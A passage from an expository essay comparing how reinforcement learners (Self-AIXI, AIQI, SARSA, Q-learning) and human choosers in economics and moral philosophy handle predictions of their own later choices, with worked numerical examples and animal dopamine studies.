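Wyeth and colleagues also found an inconsistency in Catt and colleagues' definition of Self-AIXI's values. One formula weights each policy by its probability before the action under consideration, while the rest of the paper implies that the agent should update those weights as if it had taken the action. Wyeth and colleagues believe the formula is a mistake. They remark that an agent using it would in effect follow causal decision theory for a single step, where the rest of the paper implies evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects, and evidential decision theory judges it by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it.

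The two versions can disagree about investing. Let the finisher again have a weight of 1/7, but suppose that finishers invest in 80% of projects and quitters in 20%. Investing is then evidence of being a finisher:

| Version | Weight on the finisher | q | Value of investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (weights from before the action) | 1/7 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Evidential (weights updated on investing) | 2/5 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

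The causal version declines and the evidential version invests. But being evidential doesn't always help. With a starting weight below 1/18, the evidential version declines too. And if quitters invested in 80% of projects and finishers in 20%, investing would be evidence of being a quitter. With a starting weight of 0.4, the causal version would then have a q of 0.48 and invest, while the evidential version would have a q of 0.3 and decline.

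In both versions, the agent's actions change its beliefs about its own policy but not about its environment. The "embedded" agents of Meulemans and colleagues can also treat their actions as evidence about the environment, because each of their hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent's own behaviour.

An agent's model of itself matters when the world contains similar agents. Suppose two identical agents play a game in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. An agent with separate beliefs about itself and its opponent expects to gain 1 by defecting, whatever it thinks the opponent will do. An embedded agent that knows its opponent is a copy expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

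### A self-model that never recovers

Meulemans and colleagues say that including Self-AIXI's own policy in ζ is crucial for the convergence result. But an agent can meet this requirement and still never recover from its pessimism.

Suppose the investor always declines but would always finish a project if it had invested. One of its hypotheses describes this policy exactly. Another describes a policy that also always declines but would abandon any project. Refusals support both hypotheses equally, so the causal version of the agent never learns which is right.

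The evidential version has a different problem. To estimate the value of investing, it must update on having invested, an event to which both hypotheses assign zero probability. The update therefore eliminates both hypotheses, including the true one. The forecast then comes from the remaining policies in the mixture, which may all quit.

AIXI can get stuck too, but because of false beliefs about its environment, whereas Self-AIXI can get stuck even when it knows its environment perfectly. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter show that AIXI may keep a bias from its starting weights indefinitely because it doesn't explore enough to correct it. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI keep following any given computable policy, as long as that policy's expected rewards don't fall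 too close to zero.

### How exploration repairs the self-model

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, add ε-greedy exploration to Self-AIXI and prove that the resulting agent is near-optimal in the limit. Their proof requires the grain-of-truth condition for both the agent's policy and its environment, but it does not require the off-policy condition. They write the exploration rate as τ and use ε for the shortfall from optimality.

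With τ = 0.1 and two actions, the pessimistic investor invests at random in 5% of its opportunities and then finishes with probability 0.95. In the original example, where investing isn't evidence about finishing, one finished project raises q from 0.3 to 0.5. The agent now invests on purpose and earns an average of 3 × 0.95 − 1 = 1.85 from each project it starts.

The proof extends this to any number of later steps. Under the grain-of-truth condition, the agent's combined predictions of its own actions and the environment become accurate along its actual history. Exploration makes them accurate for untried actions as well. Each of k actions has a probability of at least τ/k, so a large error in the predictions that follow any one of them would noticeably raise the overall error. With two actions and τ = 0.1, an overall error of D allows an error of at most 2D/0.05 = 40D after either action.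 The multiplier grows quickly for sequences of actions, reaching 16,000 for three in a row, but D shrinks to zero, so the error after any fixed number of hypothetical steps does too.

The agent's action values are then nearly correct, so its greedy action really is close to the best one for an agent that will go on behaving as it does. The one-step gap, which is now the difference between the best action's true value and the average value of the agent's exploring policy, eventually falls to about 2τ or less. (Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Kim and Lee scale values to the same range.)

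What remains is to show that small one-step gaps imply a small total gap, meaning the difference between the optimal value and the agent's value. For any history,

total gap now ≤ one-step gap now + γ × (expected total gap after the next step)

The next step uses the action for which the agent's value is furthest below the optimal value. Applying the inequality again to the gap on its right-hand side gives a second one-step gap, multiplied by γ, and a total gap multiplied by γ². After L steps, the remaining total gap has a weight of at most γ^L, which is about 0.005 for γ = 0.9 and L = 50. The discounted one-step gaps add up to at most 2τ/(1 − γ).

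These sums follow a hypothetical path that the agent may never take. Catt and colleagues needed their off-policy condition to control what happens off the agent's usual path, and Kim and Lee use exploration for the same purpose.

For γ = 0.9, the bound on the final shortfall is 0.02 when τ = 0.001. It reaches 1 when τ = 0.05, which guarantees nothing because values can't differ by more than 1. These are worst cases, and the investor does well with τ = 0.1. The theorem also doesn't specify how long the agent needs to get near the limit.

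The result doesn't cover the original Self-AIXI, which may never try an action that its self-model undervalues. The exploring version tries every action with a fixed probability, so it can't keep a false forecast of what it would do afterwards. But it must keep making random moves, so it comes close to the optimum without quite reaching it.

Those random moves can also be fatal. An agent that explores forever at a fixed rate will eventually step off any ledge it keeps crossing. Catt and colleagues chose a weaker standard of success partly because agents that meet certain stronger standards are sure to die. In Kim and Lee's theorem, the standard is the best policy available from the agent's present position. Death isn't a failure by that standard, because no policy can do better once the agent has destroyed itself.

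### Learning from another agent's history

Kim and Lee's main subject is another agent, AIQI, short for "Universal AI with Q-Induction". It learns to predict the total reward that will follow each action over a fixed number of steps, and picks the action with the highest prediction, apart from some random exploration. It has no model of its environment and no separate model of its actions. Its predictions account for its future behaviour only through the rewards it has already collected, as in the Monte Carlo methods from the background section.

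They prove that AIQI can come as close to optimal as the designer likes, again under a grain-of-truth condition. For a final shortfall of at most 0.1 with γ = 0.9, their theorem requires an exploration rate of at most 0.001 and predictions that cover 66 steps.

This guarantee applies only if AIQI learns from its own history. Suppose it learns from the records of an investor that finished only 20% of its projects. Investing earned that investor 3 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.4 on average, so AIQI predicts −0.4 and prefers to decline, although it would finish the projects itself. AIXI can learn from the same records that finishing pays 3 and plan to finish, so it values investing at 2.

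Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way even when the records contain enough information for some other policy to become optimal. Hutter had shown that AIXI always succeeds in such cases. In the terms of the earlier sections, AIQI evaluates the behaviour policy that produced its data, and goes wrong when that policy isn't its own.

Catt and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for Self-AIXI, but they also assume that the policy the self-model predicts becomes at least as good, by the agent's own estimate, as a sequence of policies that learns to act optimally. A self-model trained on the 20% investor's actions would not satisfy this assumption, because it would predict that the agent will abandon most of its projects. Catt and colleagues had not yet found an interesting set of policies and environments for which the assumption holds.

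## Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Decades before anyone compared SARSA with Q-learning, economists and philosophers were asking what people should assume about their own later choices. In their examples, those choices usually go wrong because the person's preferences change. A smoker may sincerely plan to quit on Monday, then prefer to keep smoking when Monday comes. An exploring learner, by contrast, departs from its best policy at random.

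### Plans that a later self will not carry out

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered someone who must spread a fixed stock of goods over a period of time. The person picks the plan that looks best today but can reconsider it at any later date. Strotz showed that, in general, the person will not keep to the plan even if everything turns out as expected.

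The reason is the way people discount the future. Let λ(t) be the weight a person gives to satisfaction that is t periods away. As time passes, every future date comes closer and its weight changes, so the person may come to weigh two dates against each other differently. Strotz proved that the original plan is certain to remain the best one only if

λ(t) = kᵗ

for some constant k. With k = 0.9, each period counts for 0.9 of the one before it, however far away the two periods are. Strotz called this the "harmony case".

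In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) study a simple form of time-inconsistent preferences. The present has a weight of 1, and every later period has the same smaller weight, β. They observe that in February almost anyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but most people would put the work off when 1 April arrived. With β = 0.8, the seven hours count as 5.6 in February and the eight hours as 6.4, so the earlier date is better. On 1 April the seven hours count in full and the eight hours still count as 6.4, so the later date is better.

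People who don't notice this inconsistency keep making plans and breaking them, which later writers call naive or myopic choice. Those who do notice can precommit, by removing some of their later options or attaching penalties to them. Strotz had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. If they can't precommit, they can choose the best plan among those they will carry out. Strotz called this "consistent planning", and it is now usually called sophisticated choice.

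Strotz thought uncertainty explained why people don't precommit more often. Someone who can't be sure of their future tastes and opportunities will also give something up to keep their options open.

### The potential addict

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* compares the different kinds of chooser using a two-decision version of the problem from a 1976 paper by Peter Hammond. A person is considering whether to try an addictive drug. At first, they would most like to take the drug for a while and stop before it does any harm. Their second choice is never to start, and their last is addiction. But once they have started, they will prefer to continue.

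| Chooser | First decision | Second decision | Outcome by the original ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Takes the drug, planning to stop | Continues | Worst |
| Sophisticated | Refuses, predicting addiction | Never arises | Second best |
| Resolute | Takes the drug, resolved to stop | Stops, though continuing now looks better | Best |

The resolute chooser comes from McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Resolute choosers adopt the plan that looks best at the start and treat that judgement as settling the later choice too. They regard having adopted the plan as a reason to carry it out. Sophisticated choosers instead predict what they will later prefer and rule out any plan that depends on acting against those preferences.

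McClennen developed the idea mainly for people whose tastes stay the same but who violate expected utility theory, the standard theory that weights each outcome by its probability. Suppose a person has an 89% chance of getting nothing and an 11% chance of getting to choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11. At the start, planning to gamble gives a 10% chance of $5 million, and planning to take the sure sum gives an 11% chance of $1 million. Many people prefer the 10% chance of $5 million.

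The same people typically prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery that gives an 11% chance of the gamble and otherwise pays $1 million. If they ignore what might have happened earlier, this preference commits them to taking the certain million at the later choice. The naive person therefore plans to gamble but takes the million instead. The sophisticated person predicts this and rules out the gamble when planning, while the resolute person gambles as planned.

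### Whether resolutions can bind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* questions whether resolute choice makes sense on the usual reading of a decision tree. If a person's preferences take everything into account, it is hard to see what choosing against them would mean. Someone who values keeping to their plans should include that value when they rank the outcomes. They would then prefer to keep to the plan and would need no resolution to do so. The entry suggests that defenders of resolute choice may be thinking of later "choices" at which the person isn't really free to choose.

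One example is Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens. He would most like to sail past unrestrained and continue home, but he knows that their song will make him want to stay. A sophisticated Ulysses has himself tied to the mast and gets home with some humiliation. If he could simply resolve to sail on, he would get home without it. McClennen counts avoiding such losses as a practical argument for resolute choice, since sophisticated choosers often have to accept them to protect themselves from their own later choices.

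According to the encyclopedia, resolute choice doesn't apply to Ulysses, because the song changes his attitudes. Lotito, however, applies it to the potential addict, whose preferences also change. Whatever the theory's scope, its practical value depends on whether the resolution will in fact hold. If it fails, the resolute chooser, having taken the drug, ends up an addict like the naive one.

### When accurate self-prediction helps and when it hurts

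The potential addict does better by predicting the later choice correctly. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that this isn't always so. They consider a task that a person must do exactly once before a deadline. In each period the person either does it now or waits, and can't commit to a later date. They compare people who have the same present bias but different beliefs about their future behaviour:

naive value of waiting = β × (best result still available)

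sophisticated value of waiting = β × (result of what the person will actually do)

Naive people think they will be free of the bias from the next period on. Sophisticated people know they won't be, and work backwards from the deadline to predict when they would do the task.

Suppose a cinema shows films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 on four successive Saturdays, and β = 1/2. In one version, a person has to spend one of these Saturdays writing a report and miss that day's film. The loss is immediate, and the report's benefit comes later and is the same whichever Saturday they choose. In the other version, the person has a coupon for just one film, so the reward is immediate.

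| | Report: week written | Film missed | Coupon: week used | Film seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 1 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Naive | 4 | 13 | 3 | 8 |
| Sophisticated | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The naive person puts off the report in week 1 because missing a film worth 5 next week feels like a loss of 2.5, which is less than losing 3 now. In week 2, the person compares a loss of 5 now with a loss next week that feels like 4, and in week 3, a loss of 8 with one that feels like 6.5. The person waits each time and finally has to miss the best film.

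The sophisticated person foresees that in week 3 they would choose to wait. Waiting in week 2 would therefore mean missing the film worth 13, which feels like a loss of 6.5, so they will write the report in week 2. Knowing this, they can safely see the first film. Correct prediction limits the delay to one week but doesn't remove it.

With the coupon, correctly predicting one's own behaviour leads to a worse outcome. In week 3, either person would rather see the film worth 8 than wait for next week's film, which seems worth only 6.5. A sophisticated person foresees this, so in week 2 they would compare 5 now with 4 for the week 3 film and use the coupon. They foresee that too, so in week 1 they compare 3 now with 2.5 for the week 2 film and use the coupon on the worst film. The naive person plans to wait for the film worth 13, but gives in at week 3 and sees the film worth 8.

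### How small errors accumulate

O'Donoghue and Rabin measure losses from a long-run point of view that weights all periods equally. They prove that even a very small present bias can cause large losses, but only for naive people when costs are immediate and only for sophisticated people when rewards are immediate.

A bias of β = 0.9 is enough to illustrate both results. Suppose a report takes 10 hours to write in the first week and a tenth longer with every week of delay, and the deadline is in week 21. Delaying by a week always looks worthwhile, because 11 hours next week feels like 9.9 hours now. The naive person always intends to write the report the following week, and so spends 67 hours on it in the final week.

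A two-week delay doesn't look worthwhile, because 12.1 hours of work later feels like 10.9, more than the 10 it would take now. The sophisticated person works back from the deadline and sees that they would put the report off in week 20. In week 19 they would therefore write it, because putting it off would mean a two-week delay. The same reasoning applies to week 17, week 15 and so on back to week 1, so they write the report at once, in 10 hours.

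In another version of the example, the person has a bottle of wine instead of the report. The wine gives 10 units of pleasure if opened in week 1, and 10% more for each week they wait. The naive person waits until week 20 and gets 61 units, close to the maximum of 67. The sophisticated person knows that they would open it in week 20, so they see no point in waiting in week 19, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier week. They therefore open it in week 1 and get 10 units.

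Both rules of thumb fail in more complicated tasks. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example with β = 1/2 and immediate rewards of 6, 11 and 21 for using a coupon in weeks 1, 2 and 3. With one coupon, the sophisticated person takes the 6 and the naive person takes the 11. With two coupons and a limit of one per week, the sophisticated person takes the 11 and the 21, the best possible result, while the naive person takes the 6 and the 11. The sophisticated person knows that if they used one coupon in week 1, they would use the other in week 2. Waiting forces them to use the coupons in weeks 2 and 3.

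A sophisticated person may also do an unpleasant task earlier than someone with no bias at all. In another of their examples, a student can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. From the long-run point of view, the three days are worth 9, 10 and 5. The student knows that on Saturday they would put the paper off until Sunday, so they write it on Friday. This resembles SARSA's choice in the ledge example, where the agent settles for a detour worth 8 because it won't cross the ledge reliably enough to collect 10.

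### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers discuss a similar case but ask what a person ought to do. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced it in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, which would be the worst outcome. Only his own later choices would stop him from writing it. If he declines, someone else will write an adequate review.

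Suppose the best outcome is worth 10, the adequate review 6 and no review 0:

| View | What counts as the result of accepting | Value of accepting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actualism | What he would in fact do afterwards | 0 | Decline |
| Possibilism | The best he could do afterwards | 10 | Accept |

Jackson and Pargetter defend actualism. The usual objection is that it lets people escape obligations through their own bad character. It excuses a lazy professor from accepting the invitation that a conscientious one ought to accept. If a man could easily steal nothing, but will in fact steal $100 unless he steals $10, actualism even implies that he ought to steal the $10.

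Jackson and Pargetter answer that the professor also ought to accept and write. If we assess that whole course of action, it is the best one available to him, and he is open to criticism for not taking it. In the same way, the thief ought to steal nothing at all. Because they hold that the professor ought to accept and write but ought not to accept, they must give up the principle that a person who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

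He can't satisfy both requirements, since one involves accepting and the other declining. An actualist can reply that they conflict only because of his failing. If he were going to write the review, accepting would have the best result and he would have no obligation to decline.

Possibilism has the opposite difficulty. If the professor takes its advice and accepts, the worst outcome follows, as he could have predicted. The advice seems especially poor if he knows himself well and the book's authors badly need a review.

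A possibilist can answer that the professor's mistake is failing to write, not accepting. Fred Feldman's *Doing the Best We Can* (1986), which takes a possibilist approach, also allows for conditional obligations. The professor ought to accept, but if he isn't going to write, he ought to decline. The fact that he won't write doesn't imply that he ought to decline unconditionally, because he can still choose to write. Critics may find this unhelpful, since an adviser who knows that the professor won't write still has to advise him, and the conditional obligation supports telling him to decline.

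Douglas Portmore defends an intermediate view in *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011). On his view, what the professor ought to do depends on what he can secure by the intentions he forms now. If firmly resolving today to write the review would lead him to write it, he ought to make that resolution and accept. If he would put the work off whatever he resolved today, he ought to decline. This view excuses less than actualism does, because present laziness is no excuse when a resolution would overcome it. It also makes resolute choice part of the moral problem, since the professor's obligation depends on whether his resolutions are effective.

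The professor might also be unsure whether he would write the review. If he would write it with probability p, accepting is worth 10p on average, and an actualist who goes by expected value would tell him to accept when p is above 0.6. A possibilist's verdict doesn't depend on p as long as he is able to write the review.

### Comparing choosers with learners

SARSA resembles the sophisticated chooser and the actualist because it values an action on the assumption that the agent will keep behaving as it does now. Q-learning resembles the naive chooser and the possibilist because it assumes the best available behaviour will follow. If Professor Procrastinate writes one in five of the reviews he agrees to, SARSA's value for accepting will settle at 2 on average, and Q-learning's at 10.

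However, the possibilist doesn't make the naive chooser's mistake, and may not be mistaken at all. A naive Professor Procrastinate believes that he will write the review. A possibilist can know that he won't and still hold that he ought to accept. Q-learning's value of 10 is wrong as a forecast of what he will achieve, but right as the most that he could achieve. The values in the table can be read either way, so a designer has to decide how to use them.

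The comparison with the naive chooser is also weaker because exploration is random error, while the potential addict and the film-goer choose what they prefer at the time. A standard reinforcement learner has no conflict between its present and later preferences. It gives a reward t steps away the weight γᵗ, which is Strotz's harmony case, and it maximises an average over outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. If its value estimates are correct and it can choose every action freely, its best plan today remains its best plan tomorrow, so naive, sophisticated and resolute versions of it would all behave in the same way.

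Because of this difference, accurate self-prediction does not hurt SARSA as it hurts the person who opens the wine in week 1. With a fixed exploration rate and a separate value for every state and action, SARSA learns the best policy that an exploring agent can follow. Its later greedy choices serve the same goal as its present one, so predicting them correctly can only help. The wine drinker's later choices serve a different goal each week, and each correct prediction gives the drinker a reason to give in sooner. SARSA's caution reduces its reward only when its prediction is no longer correct, for example when a designer switches off exploration and the agent keeps taking the detour.

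Sophisticated choosers also look ahead, which SARSA doesn't do. The person with the report can work out in week 1 what they would do in week 19, whereas SARSA can learn the value of a later choice only from experience. Self-AIXI is a closer match because it forecasts its own actions.

Naive people can in principle learn from experience that they procrastinate. O'Donoghue and Rabin think this happens to some extent, but note that people who know they are usually too optimistic about finishing projects are often just as optimistic about the current one. A Q-learning agent's failures have even less effect, because no number of falls during exploration lowers the value it assigns to the ledge.

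A designer can make Q-learning's assumption true by switching exploration off, but a person's present bias is harder to remove. The nearest equivalent in the older literature is upbringing. Strotz supposed that most people are born with inconsistent discounting, and that parents and society teach them to plan consistently. He thought this training sometimes changes their tastes so thoroughly that they reach the harmony case, in which they can trust their plans without predicting any lapses.

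Commitment devices carry over more directly. Ulysses's ropes and a shield that stops the agent from stepping off the ledge both make the best route safe by removing a later option. The ropes work equally well whether the dangerous move would come from a changed preference or a random draw.

Neither SARSA nor Q-learning resembles the resolute chooser, because both always compare values for the current state and have no record of an earlier plan. Methods that compare whole policies, such as the information-set method that Lu and colleagues propose, come closer because the final policy can include an action at a later state that would look second-best if that state were considered alone. Even so, the agent just executes the policy that the algorithm selected and doesn't have to overcome a contrary preference when it reaches that state.

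### The choice being made now

Both learners maximise over the present action and make assumptions only about later ones. At a junction, the agent compares Q(s,a) for each exit and doesn't need to know how likely it is to take any of them. Those probabilities affect SARSA's estimates only one step earlier, when it values the action that led to the junction. Neither learner therefore depends on whether people who are still deciding what to do can assign probabilities to their own options, a disputed question that Wlodek Rabinowicz examines in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). Professor Procrastinate can estimate how likely he is to write the review without estimating how likely he is to accept it.

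### Dopamine recordings from monkeys and rats

Experiments on animals have tested whether the brain's learning signals reflect the value of the action the animal will take or of the best action available. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain tend to fire more when events turn out better than expected and less when they turn out worse. Many neuroscientists therefore compare the neurons' activity to the gap between the new and old estimates in the update rules. When the animal learns from a cue that it now has a choice, the neurons' response should reflect the value of having it.

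The learning rules predict different responses on trials where the animal picks the worse option. Suppose one option pays off 75% of the time and the other 25%, and an animal picks the better one on three trials in four:

| Rule | Value when the animal picks the better option | Value when it picks the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| SARSA | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Expected SARSA | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Q-learning | 0.75 | 0.75 |

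Genela Morris and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys for *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode Decisions for Future Action* (2006). The monkeys had learned that different pictures led to reward with different probabilities. On some trials they were instructed which action to take, and on others they chose between two pictures. They tended to divide their choices in line with the chances of reward, so they sometimes chose the worse picture, which gave the researchers plenty of informative trials.

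The dopamine neurons' response to the pictures varied with the value of the action the monkey was about to take, as SARSA predicts. Morris and colleagues concluded that another part of the brain had probably already made the decision and passed it to these neurons. On this account, the neurons help shape future decisions but don't make the current one.

Matthew Roesch, Donna Calu and Geoffrey Schoenbaum found a different result in rats, which they reported in *Dopamine Neurons Encode the Better Option in Rats Deciding Between Differently Delayed or Sized Rewards* (2007). In their task, one odour meant that only the left well would give a reward, another meant that only the right well would, and a third meant that the rat could choose either. The researchers changed the size or delay of the rewards from one block of trials to the next, so the rats had to keep learning which well was better.

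As Q-learning predicts, the neurons' initial response on free-choice trials reflected the better option, even when the rat then chose the worse one.

The experiments differed in too many ways for one to refute the other. The monkeys chose between familiar pictures, while the rats' rewards kept changing. The recordings came from different parts of the midbrain, mainly the substantia nigra in the monkeys and the ventral tegmental area in the rats. If a rat hadn't yet decided when it smelled the odour, the first neural response couldn't have been based on its decision, and might have reflected the best option for that reason alone.

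The results also cover only the simplest case, in which each choice led directly to a reward or to none. They don't show how an animal values an action whose outcome depends on a long series of its own later choices. A signal that follows SARSA's rule doesn't imply that the monkey forecasts its own behaviour either, since SARSA makes no such forecast.

### What people assume about themselves

O'Donoghue and Rabin find signs of both sophistication and naivety in everyday behaviour. People join savings clubs that restrict access to their money, and check into clinics to stop drinking. Someone who expected to behave well would see no reason to do either. But people also repeatedly give in to tempting food or cigarettes while predicting that they will have more willpower tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that most people foresee some of their lapses but not all of them.

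Such behaviour can reveal inconsistent preferences even when no commitment device is available. In one of their examples, a person with β = 1/2 can do a task in period 1 at a cost of 1 with no reward, or in period 3 for a reward of 1 at no cost. Doing it in period 2 brings an immediate reward of 5 and a later cost of 8. Nobody with consistent preferences would choose period 1, because period 3 has a higher reward and a lower cost. A sophisticated person does choose it, because they know that if they waited, they would give in to the temptation in period 2.

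John Hey and Gianna Lotito looked for the three types of chooser in *Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2009) by observing the decisions people made in risky decision trees and the values they placed on those trees. Most participants behaved as naive or resolute choosers, with slightly more of them naive, and very few were sophisticated. This result is awkward for economists, who often assume sophistication because it fits their usual assumption that people predict correctly. But the experiment concerned choices between gambles, and people may know more about their own weakness for cigarettes than about their attitude to an unfamiliar lottery.

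People can also expect too little of themselves. Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw propose in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation* (2020) that several features of anxiety come from unwarranted pessimism about one's own later choices. An anxious person may judge a danger correctly but doubt that they will later act to avoid it. Zorowitz and colleagues model this pessimism with the same mixture of best and worst next values that makes Q(κ) cautious.

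This can make fear spread. Suppose a corridor leads through several rooms to a hazard worth −100, and a person can turn back safely from every room for a value of 0. Someone who trusts themselves to turn back in time values every room at 0, but someone who gives a weight of 0.5 to the worst choice values the last room at −50, the one before it at −25 and the one before that at −12.5. The second person feels threatened well before they are in danger. They may refuse a small reward, say 5, for entering the corridor, although they could collect it and leave safely.

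The same assumption can explain why the avoidance lasts. A person who never enters the corridor can't discover that they would have turned back, much as the investor in the previous section never learned that it would finish its projects. A false belief about the hazard could produce the same avoidance, but correcting it would take different evidence. Telling the person that the hazard is rare or mild wouldn't help much if they already know this and doubt only their own response.

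Zorowitz and colleagues support their proposal with simulations that reproduce exaggerated judgements of threat, the spread of fear to harmless situations and persistent avoidance. The simulations show that pessimism about later choices is enough to produce these patterns, but don't establish that it causes them in patients. A direct test would need to measure how anxious people expect to act separately from how dangerous they think the situation is.
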